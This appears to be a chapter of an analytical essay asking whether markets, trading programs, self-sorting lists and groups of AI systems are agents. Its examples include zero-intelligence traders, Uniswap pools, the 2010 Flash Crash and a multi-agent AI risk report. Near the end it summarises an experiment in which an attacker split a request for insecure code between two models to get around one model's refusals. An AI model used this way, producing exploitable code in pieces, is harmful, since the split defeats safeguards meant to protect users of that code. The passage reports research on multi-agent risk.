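In a market of twelve copies of this program, prices varied more than in the earlier sessions but still came close to equilibrium. Allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible, was about 99%, almost the same as the students had achieved. Gode and Sunder assumed their software was faulty and spent months checking it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

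Gode and Sunder (1993) reported in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* that the budget constraint was enough to raise efficiency close to 100%. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. Traders without the constraint named any price in the range, including prices at which they lost money, and their price charts looked very different from the students'. Adding the constraint removed much of that difference.

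### Why such a weak constraint does so much

The effect is easy to calculate in a market with four traders. Anna values a unit at 150 and Ben values one at 70. Supplying a unit costs Carla 50 and David 130. Each can trade once. The largest possible total gain is 100, which occurs if Anna buys from Carla and Ben and David do not trade.

Suppose first that there is no budget constraint. Any bid can then match any ask, so if trading continues for long enough, both buyers buy and both sellers sell. The buyers' values add up to 220 and the sellers' costs to 180, so the total gain is 40 whoever trades with whom, and efficiency is 40%.

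With the constraint, Ben never bids above 70 and David never asks for less than 130, so those two cannot trade with each other. Anna might still buy from David, and Ben from Carla, which again gives a total gain of only 40. But such trades need a lucky pair of prices. If the market repeatedly picks one buyer and one seller at random, a buyer with value v and a seller with a lower cost c agree with probability

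(v − c)² / (2v × (200 − c)).

This is 22.2% for Anna and Carla, and 1.9% for each of the two inferior pairs. Anna and Carla therefore make the first trade 85% of the time, and efficiency averages 91%.

Now suppose we keep the same four traders and change only the rules of exchange, so that all four name a price in each round and the market matches the highest bid with the lowest ask. Anna usually outbids Ben, and Carla usually undercuts David, so the best pair trades first 93% of the time and efficiency averages 96%.

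Sunder describes a similar model in which one buyer and one seller should trade with each other but face rivals who should not trade. Expected efficiency is at least about 80% even with an unlimited number of rivals, and it is higher with fewer rivals.

### What random traders do not achieve

A market can be highly efficient without trading at the equilibrium price. Anna and Carla create a gain of 100 whether they trade at 60 or at 140, because the price only divides the gain between them. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among zero-intelligence traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of this gap is predictable from the probabilities.

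Suppose a few buyers all value a unit at 150 and many sellers can each supply one for 50. Competition between the sellers should bring the price down to 50. But zero-intelligence sellers ask for random amounts from 50 to 200, so no trade can happen below 50 and most happen well above it. If traders meet in random pairs and split the difference between bid and ask, the average price is 100, twice the equilibrium. Letting many sellers compete for each buyer would lower the average, but it would still be above 50. A profit-seeking seller who had failed to sell would have a reason to ask for less next time, but a zero-intelligence seller draws another random number. Cliff and Bruten's result therefore means that the 1993 finding holds for efficiency in general, but for prices only where supply and demand are roughly symmetric.

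The efficiency result also depends on details of the auction. In the original experiment, every trade cancelled all the waiting bids and asks, and the traders then drew new ones. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the experiment and traces its results to a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes the redrawing, so a trader who has named a bad price no longer gets a new one whenever somebody else trades. It finds that the budget constraint is then no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning by the traders raises efficiency sharply without redrawing, but slightly lowers it with redrawing. Frequent redrawing therefore seems to substitute partly for intelligence.

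The budget constraint is also arguably not part of the market, though Sunder considers it almost indistinguishable from the budget and settlement rules that markets impose on their members. That comparison is fair in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the costs and values and the software can reject any losing offer. An ordinary exchange can turn away a buyer who has no money, but it has no information about what the goods are worth to her. Outside the laboratory, the rule against losing trades would usually have to be in the trader's program. The program would then have a derived purpose, because it would serve its owner's interests to a small extent, but that purpose still would not be to make the market efficient.

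Random traders can also reproduce some features of real markets. Scientific American reported on one such model, which researchers compared with 21 months of data from the London Stock Exchange. The model accounted for 96% of the variance in the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and for three quarters of the fluctuations in a standard measure of risk. People with elaborate plans can produce the same overall patterns as random traders, and the researchers did not conclude that stock traders are unintelligent.

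So a market's efficiency or the size of its spread gives little evidence about whether anyone in it was pursuing a goal. The traders' bids and asks are better evidence, and the behaviour test could use them to compare profit-seeking with random choice. Efficiency also does not show that individual traders are doing well. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to search for better strategies in a market of zero-intelligence traders and found some that were more profitable.

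Sunder suggests that "a certain kind of intelligence" is embedded in the rules of markets. The rules of the 1993 auction could produce an efficient outcome even if no trader wanted one. Whether a market could itself be an agent is a separate question.

### A pool that trades with anyone

Uniswap is a set of programs for exchanging digital assets on Ethereum, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and that can also run code. It has no order book. Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson (2020), in *Uniswap v2 Core*, describe how it works instead. Each pair of assets has its own program, which holds a pool of both, and people called liquidity providers deposit the assets in return for a share of the fees. Anyone can take some of one asset out by putting enough of the other in. Apart from fees, the rule is that the product of the two holdings must not fall:

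x × y ≥ k,

where x and y are the quantities of the two assets after the trade, and k is the product before it.

A pool that holds 10 X and 1,000 Y has a k of 10,000. The quoted price of X, which is the price for a very small purchase, is the ratio of the holdings, 1,000/10 = 100 Y. A buyer who takes 1 X leaves 9 X in the pool. The pool must then hold 10,000/9 = 1,111.11 Y, so the buyer pays 111.11 Y. The new quoted price is 1,111.11/9 = 123.46 Y.

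| X bought from the original pool | Y paid | Average price per X | Quoted price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111.11 | 111.11 | 123.46 |
| 2 | 250 | 125 | 156.25 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

No payment can buy all 10 X, because the product would then be zero. The same order moves the price less in a larger pool. If the pool held 1,000 X and 100,000 Y, the same purchase of 1 X would cost 100.10 Y and raise the quoted price to only 100.20.

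Real pools deduct a 0.3% fee from the payment before checking the product. The buyer of 1 X therefore pays 111.45 Y, and the extra 0.33 Y stays in the pool for the liquidity providers.

The rule doesn't take into account the price of X anywhere else. Adams and colleagues explain that the quoted price still tends to track the wider market because arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences, trade with the pool whenever the gap is larger than the fee. Suppose that X still sells for 100 Y elsewhere after the purchase of 1 X. Ignoring fees, an arbitrageur can buy 1 X there for 100 Y and sell it to the pool for 111.11 Y. The arbitrageur does this for the 11.11 Y profit, and the quoted price returns to 100 as a side effect.

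### Why the pool is a market mechanism

An ordinary exchange matches buyers with sellers and owns none of the goods. The pool looks more like a dealer, because it owns both assets, is the other party to every trade, and can gain or lose money. If the outside price of X rises from 100 to 121 Y, arbitrageurs buy X from the pool until it holds 9.09 X and 1,100 Y. These holdings are worth 2,200 Y at the new price, but the original 10 X and 1,000 Y would have been worth 2,210 Y. Unless fees make up the difference, the liquidity providers are 10 Y worse off than if they had kept their assets out of the pool.

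A trader decides whether to trade, when, and at what price, or uses a program that does. The pool never starts a trade and cannot refuse one that meets its condition. It converts orders into trades and prices using a public formula, as a market mechanism does. The people who deposit assets in the pool or trade against it decide whether the terms suit them.

This classification depends more on the formula's role than on the formula itself. A dealer on an ordinary exchange could use the same formula to calculate limit orders. The formula would then be the dealer's trading rule, and the exchange's matching rules would be the market mechanism. So calling the pool a mechanism doesn't settle whether it is an agent, because a fixed trading rule might not be an agent either.

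The adaptation test gives more direct evidence against the pool being an agent. Suppose people elsewhere lose interest in X and its price falls from 100 Y to 1 Y. Arbitrageurs sell X to the pool until it holds 100 X and 100 Y. The pool has now given up 900 Y for 90 X that are worth 90 Y. Any owner managing the holdings for profit would have stopped buying X long before this, but the pool follows the same rule throughout.

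Including the designers in the system let the thermostat pass this test, but it helps less here because nobody can rewrite the code of an existing pool. The holder of a certain key can, however, switch on an additional charge, taken from the liquidity providers' fees. The providers can respond by withdrawing their assets, and if enough do, the formula keeps working with almost nothing to trade.

Someone can also move the pool's price on purpose. Adams and colleagues describe an attack on programs that relied on prices from the first version of Uniswap. Suppose another program pays out a bet based on the pool's price. An attacker buys 5 X for 1,000 Y, which raises the price from 100 to 400, triggers the payment, and then sells the 5 X back. The round trip costs about 3 Y in fees. The second version makes this harder by recording prices over time so other programs can use an average. The attacker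 then has to keep the price wrong for longer, while arbitrageurs make money by correcting it.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices rapidly fell and recovered in what became known as the Flash Crash. Almost five months later, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

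Much of the account concerns the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had already been volatile that day, and there were fewer waiting orders than usual. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in the market. The program's main instruction was to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

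The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, using both human traders and programs that used price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try not to hold many contracts for long. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they then began to sell. Few other buyers wanted to keep the contracts, so the fast traders increasingly sold them to one another, which the official report calls the "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half of the volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

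The selling program could not distinguish these resales from purchases by investors who meant to keep the contracts. It sold faster because volume had gone up. Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* says that the jump in volume sped up the sale and so probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

The E-mini lost more than 5% in the four and a half minutes after 2:41. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, more buyers had appeared, and the price steadied and then rose. The selling program carried on until about 2:51.

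### A simplified model of the feedback

The following model is a simplification that isolates the link between volume and selling. It is not an estimate of what happened on the day. Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and that fast traders resell each contract from the program m times before someone keeps it. Each contract that the program sells then adds 1 + m trades to the total, so

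next volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × (1 + m) × current volume.

If nobody resells the program's contracts, m is zero. Volume starts at 10,000, rises to 10,900 in the next minute, then to 10,981, and settles near 10,989. The program's own trades slightly increase the volume it measures, but each further increase is smaller and volume soon levels off.

In general, volume settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + m)), as long as 0.09 × (1 + m) is less than 1.

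| Resales per contract (m) | Volume per minute settles near | Program then sells per minute | Time to sell 75,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 | 38 minutes |
| 8 | 52,632 | 4,737 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | never settles | keeps rising | does not apply |

Above about m = 10.1, each contract sold leads to more than one further sale by the program, and volume grows without limit. With m at 12, volume rises from 10,000 to about 70,000 in four minutes, and the program sells all 75,000 contracts within ten minutes. In practice the growth would end there, because the program would have nothing left to sell.

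The program has the same instruction and the same share of the volume in every row, but it sells slowly or very fast depending on what other traders do with the contracts.

Stopping trading for five seconds does not change the equation, but it can help by lowering m if buyers who intend to keep their contracts arrive during the pause. If m fell from 12 to 1, volume would head back towards 12,195 even with the program still running. The official account of the recovery fits this pattern. However, the model holds m constant within each run, whereas real resales probably became more common as other buyers withdrew. The model also contains no prices, and heavy selling lowers the price only if buyers do not match it.

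### Did the selling program cause the crash?

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official findings did not convince everyone in the business, and its headline suggested that the hot-potato trading might be a red herring. Figures in the official report lend some support to these doubts. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts when the exchange stopped trading, and it sold more than half of its total afterwards, under the same rule, while the price was recovering. Other sellers mattered too. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, and the program accounted for less than half of this.

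Kyle notes that the fast traders dampened the fall in the first few minutes by buying, and later made it worse by selling what they had bought. He adds that human market makers also trade a great deal, hold positions briefly and take losses to get out of bad ones.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, with contributing to the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them, a practice called spoofing. Such orders make it look as if many contracts are about to be sold, which encourages others to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much he had contributed to the crash.

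The program probably contributed to the crash but was not sufficient to cause it. In a deep market with patient buyers, the same instruction would have produced a slower sale and a smaller fall. Without a sale of this size, the fast traders would have had fewer contracts to pass around. Nobody in the official account was aiming for a crash. The fund company wanted protection against falling prices, and it received less for each contract it sold at a lower price. The fast traders wanted to avoid being left with contracts. The selling program would have followed the same rule if each sale had moved the price twice as far, or not at all.

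### Influencing a market and steering it

A system influences a market if prices or trades would have been different without it. The selling program, the random traders and the constant-product pool all had influence in this sense. A system steers a market if it adjusts its behavior to bring some market outcome, such as a price, closer to a target. Neither the program nor the random traders did this, and the pool only maintains a relation between its own holdings.

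Sarao and the Uniswap attacker were steering the market. The attacker bought 5 X to raise the price, and would have had no reason to buy them if the purchase had left the price at 100. If the pool had been ten times larger, the attacker would have had to buy 50 X for the same effect. The adaptation test checks for this sensitivity to the effects of one's actions. The fund's selling program had a far larger effect on the market than the attacker had on a small pool, but it had none of this sensitivity.

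The distinction is less clear when a fixed rule has a target. Suppose a program with plenty of money buys K units for every point the latest price is below 100, and sells K units for every point above. With the earlier price equation and no orders from anyone else, the distance from 100 is multiplied by 1 − λK at each step, where λ is the price impact of one unit. If λK is 0.5, a price of 104 falls to 102 and then to 101. The program regulates the price as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, and central banks that defend a fixed exchange rate do something similar.

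If the market then thins and λ becomes five times as large, λK rises to 2.5. The price goes from 104 to 94, then 109, then 86.5. A person who wanted the price to stay at 100 would notice these swings and place smaller orders, whereas the program places larger ones because each price is further from the target than the last. In the original market, the program fits the definition of steering about as well as a thermostat fits that of controlling a room's temperature, but it cannot adapt when the effect of its orders changes.

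To tell whether a trader is steering, an investigator therefore needs to look at more than how far the price moved. Suppose the price returns to 100 after many unrelated disturbances, and each time one trader's orders change by the amount needed to bring it back. This would be good evidence of steering, because luck is unlikely to produce the right order in so many different conditions. If the trader also changed the size of its orders whenever their price impact changed, it would be doing something the fixed rule can't.

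An agent also does not need to steer a market. A woman who invests $500 a month for retirement may compare funds, switch when fees rise and sell when she needs the money. She is pursuing goals, but in a deep market her orders barely affect the price, and she has no reason to care whether they do.

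## Can many simple rules add up to an agent?

The random traders in Gode and Sunder's auction made their market almost perfectly efficient, although none of them had any goal. This raises the question of whether a group can seek a result that none of its members is seeking.

Many simple rules can together produce a pattern that nobody planned. Drivers who each try to keep a safe distance can produce a traffic jam that drifts backwards along a motorway, and in May 2010 fast traders who were each trying to get rid of contracts produced a burst of resales. It is easy to confuse this with a collection of rule-followers pursuing a goal that no member has, which takes more than a pattern. If something disturbs the collection, its members' combined behaviour has to bring it back towards the same result, by another route if the usual one is blocked. That behaviour should also change if it stops leading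 to the result.

Some collections pursue goals that their members don't have. A person can try to catch a train, for example, though none of their cells has that goal. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) describes a smaller example, in which experimenters scrambled the facial features of tadpoles and the features moved to their correct positions as the tadpoles turned into frogs. It is harder to establish how simple the members can be. Living cells are so complicated that a sceptic can always suspect an undiscovered mechanism inside them, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the same abilities in a few lines of code.

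### A list that sorts itself

Sorting algorithms, which put a jumbled list of numbers in order, are among the first programs that computer science students learn. Normally one program sees the whole list and moves the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number in a list of 100 its own copy of a rule and let all the copies run at once. They tried three rules:

- bubble: compare yourself with a neighbour, and swap places if the two of you are in the wrong order;
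- insertion: swap with your left neighbour if it is larger, but only once everything to your left is in order;
- selection: start with the leftmost place as your target, swap with whichever number is there if it is larger than you, and otherwise move your target one place to the right.

All three rules sorted the list. No element checks the whole list, but the list is in order if every number is larger than the one on its left. The bubble rule is therefore the complete sorting task, which a programmer has divided among the elements, so it would be an exaggeration to say that none of them has the sorted list as a goal.

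The experimenters then damaged some elements so that they no longer moved when their rule required it. A neighbour could still move some of these, while others were stuck in place. In both conditions, the self-sorting lists had fewer errors than the traditional programs. With one damaged but movable element, the bubble lists averaged no errors over 100 runs. They averaged 0.8 errors with two such elements and 2.64 with three.

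The rule explains this, because either member of a pair can start a swap, so a single damaged element always has a working neighbour that can do it. Errors become possible when two damaged elements are side by side in the wrong order, because neither can start the swap. The bubble lists did worst of the three when elements were stuck in place, averaging 1.91 errors with one stuck element, against 1.0 for selection. This makes sense because bubble elements swap only with their neighbours and cannot get past a stuck one, while selection elements can swap over a distance.

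### Does the list take detours?

The paper's boldest claim is about "delayed gratification", temporarily moving away from a goal to do better later. The psychologist William James treated this as a mark of intelligence. A person will walk round a wall to reach something on the other side, while two magnets separated by a piece of wood stay pressed against it.

Zhang and colleagues measured progress by "sortedness", the percentage of elements that are larger than the one on their left. Whenever sortedness fell and then rose again, they compared the two changes:

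D = (rise − fall) / fall.

For the bubble lists, D averaged 0.24 with no damaged elements, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For the insertion lists it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and for the selection lists it showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues recognised that a list moving at random would also go backwards sometimes, but they argue that the backtracking in the bubble and insertion lists is not merely random, because it increases with the number of damaged elements.

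A list of four numbers suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose the bubble rule starts with 3, 4, 1, 2. The only neighbours in the wrong order are 4 and 1, so they must swap.

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 75% | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 50% | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness drops at the first step although no element is damaged and there is no obstacle to go round. The last column counts all pairs of numbers in the wrong order, not just neighbours, and this count falls at every step. The bubble and insertion rules only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each such swap reduces the count by exactly one. By this measure, neither rule ever moves away from the sorted list, however many elements are damaged.

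So the detours depend on the choice of measure. Damage changes which swaps can happen, and this affects how often sortedness dips and how far it recovers, but the elements do not need a strategy to produce these effects. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback" and find it remarkable that such rules still get round obstacles. By contrast, they describe the tadpole's development as using feedback to reduce an error.

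The neuroscientist Karl Friston suggested a similar reading when Levin asked him how his theories applied to the sorting study, in the recorded conversation *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. Friston described the lists as organising themselves to minimise some energy function, much as a protein does when it folds, and proposed working out what that function was. For the bubble rule, the number of pairs in the wrong order is such a function. Friston thought that one could also describe the elements as making inferences and pursuing ends, but that explaining the behaviour did not require it.

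### Why do like elements gather?

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned one of two rules to each element in a list. The lists still sorted themselves. During sorting, elements with the same rule tended to gather next to each other, even though no element could detect which rule it or its neighbour was following.

The experimenters measured the share of elements whose neighbour has the same rule. This share starts at about 0.5 and ends there too, because the final order depends only on the numbers. As a control, they gave each element one of two labels but gave all of them the same rule.

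| Mixture | Highest share with different rules | Highest share in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

In the conversation with Friston, Levin compared the clustering with a baseline of 50%, which makes it look larger than it is. With 100 elements and random labels, the share typically differs from one half by about 0.05 by chance. Its highest value over a long run will therefore be well above one half even if the labels make no difference, which is probably why the controls reached 0.57 to 0.65. Compared with the controls, the effect is modest, between 0.04 and 0.12, though Zhang and colleagues report that it is statistically significant.

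They also tested an explanation based on speed. A list that used only the selection rule took about 1,100 swaps to sort, while lists that used only bubble or insertion took about 2,450 to 2,480. If selection elements reach their places early, they will be together until the slower elements catch up and separate them. Runners and walkers who start a race together soon form two groups for the same reason, without looking for others of their own kind.

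To check this, the experimenters used only the numbers 1 to 10, each ten times. The order among equal numbers doesn't matter, so sorting no longer had to break up the clusters. In the two mixtures that included selection, the clusters lasted to the end, with final clustering values of 0.65 and 0.70. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, which are about equally fast, clustering peaked 13% of the way through. The paper accepts that differences in speed can explain these results. Levin also wondered whether elements prefer neighbours of their own kind because such neighbours are more predictable, but the results don't require this explanation.

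Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the clustering may aim at a particular level, such as 0.69. The evidence for this is weak, because the clustering has to end at some level when the sorting stops. The evidence would be stronger if someone scattered the clusters halfway through and they formed again at the same level.

When the experimenters made one rule sort upwards and the other downwards, the lists settled at a sortedness of 42.5%, 73.7% or 38.3%, depending on the mixture. A list's final order depends on the rules its elements follow, not on any preference of the list as a whole.

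Hall (2026) criticised Levin's account of the algorithms in *Ep 259* of the podcast ToKCast. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, an online post that credits Hall's critique, vladiim objects that once each element acts by itself, the experimenter is studying an agent-based model, a simulation of many units that follow local rules, rather than a sorting algorithm. People have known since John Conway's *Game of Life* in 1970 that such rules can produce complex patterns, so the objection is fair as a point about novelty. vladiim also claims that elements with different strategies will of course separate, though the bubble and insertion elements hardly did. An unsurprising pattern could still be a goal, so the objection doesn't settle whether the elements' pattern is one.

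### Four signs of agency in a price cap

A market is a harder case than a list, because its members are people with goals and it often seems to resist attempts to control it. "Market" here means the traders together with the rules of exchange. Someone who suspects that a market is an agent can look for four signs, none of which requires a brain or a headquarters:

- persistence: it continues as its surroundings change, and adapts to the changes;
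- memory: past dealings affect later ones in ways that do not come down to any single participant;
- structured response: different interventions lead to different, organised reactions and not just to a general decline;
- recovery: after a disruption, the pattern returns.

In a hypothetical town, when bread costs p dollars a loaf, buyers want 120 − 10p loaves a day and bakers supply 10p. At $6, buyers want 60 loaves and bakers supply 60. If the council caps the price at $4, bakers supply only 40 loaves, while buyers want 80.

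A queue forms. Suppose that each buyer wants one loaf and that everyone values their time at $10 an hour. Forty buyers value a loaf at $8 or more, so the queue grows until the wait reaches 24 minutes, which costs each buyer $4 in time. A loaf then costs $8 in money and time together, more than before the cap. Bakers may also use cheaper flour, keep loaves back for friends or accept secret payments.

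All four signs are present. People keep exchanging bread under the cap. Past trade still affects the market through the bakers' stocks, their contracts with millers and everyone's expectations. Other interventions have other effects. A ban on imports tends to encourage smuggling, and when a currency collapses, people turn to foreign money or barter. The council tried to keep scarcity from raising the price of bread, but buyers spend more time getting it instead.

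However, these four signs are not enough to show that something is an agent, because a river shows all four and nobody thinks it is trying to reach the sea. The river persists through wet and dry years, and its bed preserves the effects of earlier floods. It forms a lake behind a dam and splits into two channels around a boulder. After a drought, the water returns to its old course.

### Does the market adapt, or only the people in it?

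The bread example involves no goals except those of the people in it. Each buyer compares the value of a loaf with its price and the wait, and each baker bakes what is profitable. If zero-intelligence programs replaced the buyers, the price cap would still leave many of them without bread, but they would not queue or offer bribes, because they are programmed only to bid random prices.

A defender of market agency can reply that people also adapt only through their parts. A person learns only when some of their nerve cells change, yet we don't conclude that only the cells have adapted. This is a good reply, because the fact that a group works through its members doesn't by itself show that the group has no goals.

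A more useful test is whether a goal for the whole explains anything that the members' goals do not. Bennett's unity condition allows talk of wants only when it unites episodes that have nothing else in common. Queues, smuggling and barter look very different, but in all of them people want things and look for ways to get them, so the condition doesn't allow us to add that the market wants to allocate scarce goods. Describing what the people want also predicts more, for instance that those who give up less by waiting will do more of the queuing, and that bakers will bake less. We have no comparable account of a woman running for a train in terms of what her cells want, so her own goal adds to the explanation.

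The adaptation test points the same way. To test whether a market raises prices in order to bring out more supply, suppose there is no price cap but flour runs short, so bakers can make only 40 loaves whatever the price. Buyers outbid one another and the price rises from $6 to $8, even though the increase brings out no extra bread. To test whether the market raises prices in order to ration the bread instead, suppose the council refunds whatever buyers pay above $4. A higher price no longer discourages anyone, but the price keeps rising because the refund makes buyers bid more. A system that used prices for rationing would have a reason to switch to another method. The people in the town may well respond by voting out the refund, but then they are acting through the council and not through the market.

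This does not rule out every goal someone might attribute to a market, but anyone who proposes one should be able to describe a change in circumstances that would make the market behave differently because it has that goal.

### Why a market is hard to drain of money

Another, more formal way to compare a market with an agent is to ask whether the market's choices are as consistent as those of a single agent with stable preferences. Two conditions matter here.

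One is that nobody can drain the agent of resources. Economists call someone a money pump if he will pay $1 to swap an apple for a pear, $1 to swap the pear for a plum, and $1 to swap the plum for an apple. After three swaps he has his apple back and is $3 poorer.

The other condition is that the agent does not pass up sure gains. Suppose a stranger offers a pepper in return for a mushroom, and two mushrooms in return for a pepper. Accepting both trades leaves a person with one extra mushroom, so someone who refuses both has passed up a sure gain. An agent whose choices all maximise one utility function meets both conditions.

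Now take a market with two goods and two traders. If a trader owns p peppers and m mushrooms, the utilities are

- Alice: log₁₀(p) + ½ log₁₀(m);
- Bob: ½ log₁₀(p) + log₁₀(m).

Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. The market accepts an offer from outside only if neither of them objects.

This market is not a money pump. Suppose Alice and Bob have already made every trade with each other that benefits both. Any division of a smaller stock of goods between them would then leave at least one of them worse off. Each accepts only offers that do them no harm, so no series of offers can get an outsider some of their goods for nothing.

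But the market does not behave like one agent with preferences about peppers and mushrooms. Let the two own 100 of each between them, and let an outsider offer 40 peppers for 40 mushrooms, all or nothing. If almost everything belongs to Alice, her utility changes by

log₁₀(140/100) + ½ log₁₀(60/100) = 0.146 − 0.111,

which is positive, so the market accepts. If almost everything belongs to Bob, the change is 0.073 − 0.222, which is negative, and the market refuses. The total stock and the offer are the same in both cases. The answer depends on who owns what, and therefore on how earlier trades happened to turn out.

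### Sure gains that nobody takes

One could reply that the market's preferences are about who gets what, not about totals. "Alice gains 40 peppers" and "Bob gains 40 peppers" are then different outcomes, and a single agent may reasonably treat them differently.

This solves the problem of ownership, but the market can still miss sure gains. Suppose an outsider offers two deals:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms;
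- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice rejects the first deal because she only loses by it, and Bob rejects the second for the same reason. If both deals had gone through, Alice would have had 2 more peppers and Bob would have lost nothing. One agent that owned all the goods would have taken both deals, but neither goes through in the market because each trader can veto each deal.

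An obvious objection is that Alice and Bob could accept both deals, and Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. They might not even need a payment afterwards. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two offers they get. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other their positions are reversed. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

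Such an agreement has to specify how the traders share the gains, and their utility functions do not determine this. The units of utility are arbitrary, so adding Alice's utility to Bob's has no fixed meaning. The traders also need some idea of fairness. For example, they might agree that each should get a utility halfway between the utilities of their own best and worst possible deals. This rule gives the same answer whatever scale each of them uses.

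Two clever traders who trust each other can therefore act as one agent when trading peppers and mushrooms. A weaker argument against market agency still applies to the markets that exist. Competition gives traders a strong incentive to find money pumps and exploit them until they disappear. It does much less to remove missed joint gains, because the people who would benefit have to find one another, agree on a split and keep to it. This is often impossible in a market with thousands of strangers. The organs of a body also compete for energy, but they can't make side deals at all. And the more Alice and Bob pool their goods and agree in advance how to share the gains, the more their arrangement resembles a partnership rather than a market.

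This argument is only limited evidence that markets are not agents, because people also pass up sure gains, and their preferences can depend on the order in which they receive offers. If missing a sure gain disqualified something from being an agent, few people would qualify. The example shows that a market is not a single maximiser of utility, but maximising utility is a much stricter standard than pursuing goals. The bread example is better evidence that markets are not agents in the ordinary sense, because the goals of buyers and bakers already explained what happened.

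### Collections of AI systems

Artificial agents could in theory coordinate much more easily than strangers in a market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that such agents can share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour more readily than animals can. It lists "emergent agency" among seven factors that could make groups of AI systems dangerous.

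Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole that none of its parts shows individually, excluding cases in which the parts' contributions merely add up. They distinguish emergent abilities from emergent goals. A group has an emergent ability if it can do something that no member can. As a possible example, they describe three narrow systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Linked together, these might design dangerous compounds that none of them could have designed alone.

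The report follows Dennett in attributing a goal wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. It may be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but that goal predicts the colony's behaviour very well. This standard is permissive enough to include the colony, and it might also include the market under the price cap, since "the cost of scarcity will come back in some form" is often a good prediction. It does not require the goal of the whole to explain more than the goals of the members.

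The evidence in the report is thin, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. They call discussion of emergence among advanced AI agents "quite speculative" and note that this is the only section about a type of risk without a case study. They mention a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central control. But they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models, and of no example that posed an obvious risk. They were writing in February 2025, when groups of such agents were still rare, so the lack of examples doesn't show that collective agency among them is impossible.

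The robots are good evidence for an emergent ability, since no single robot coordinated the plan, but weaker evidence for an emergent goal, because their engineers made them to build things. The structure is a derived purpose of the swarm, just as the sorted list is a derived purpose of its elements.

In another of the report's experiments, which involves language models more directly, an attacker wanted code with security weaknesses. A powerful model could write difficult code but refused harmful requests, while a weaker one was less careful but also less able. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the attacker split the work and gave each model the parts that it could and would do, the success rate was 43%. Hammond and colleagues treat this as accumulation, not emergence. The combination achieved much more than either model alone, but the attacker set the goal and did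 the coordinating.

Their main example of an emergent goal is a hypothetical social network whose moderation programs together shift users' political opinions, although each program only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts. Whether the shift would be a goal of the group or only a side effect depends on what would happen if opinions drifted back for some unrelated reason. If the programs then changed what they promoted until opinions had shifted again, and tried other means when the first ones failed, there would be a good case that the group was pursuing the shift. If they went on promoting whatever kept people reading, the shift would be a side effect, though no less harmful to users.

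## What changes when trading programs learn?

A fixed trading rule cannot try other means when the first ones fail, but firms rarely leave a rule alone for ever. It can change in three ways:

- the firm's staff rewrite it;
- the firm runs many rules, drops those that lose money and keeps the rest;
- the program updates its own rule as the results of its trades come in.

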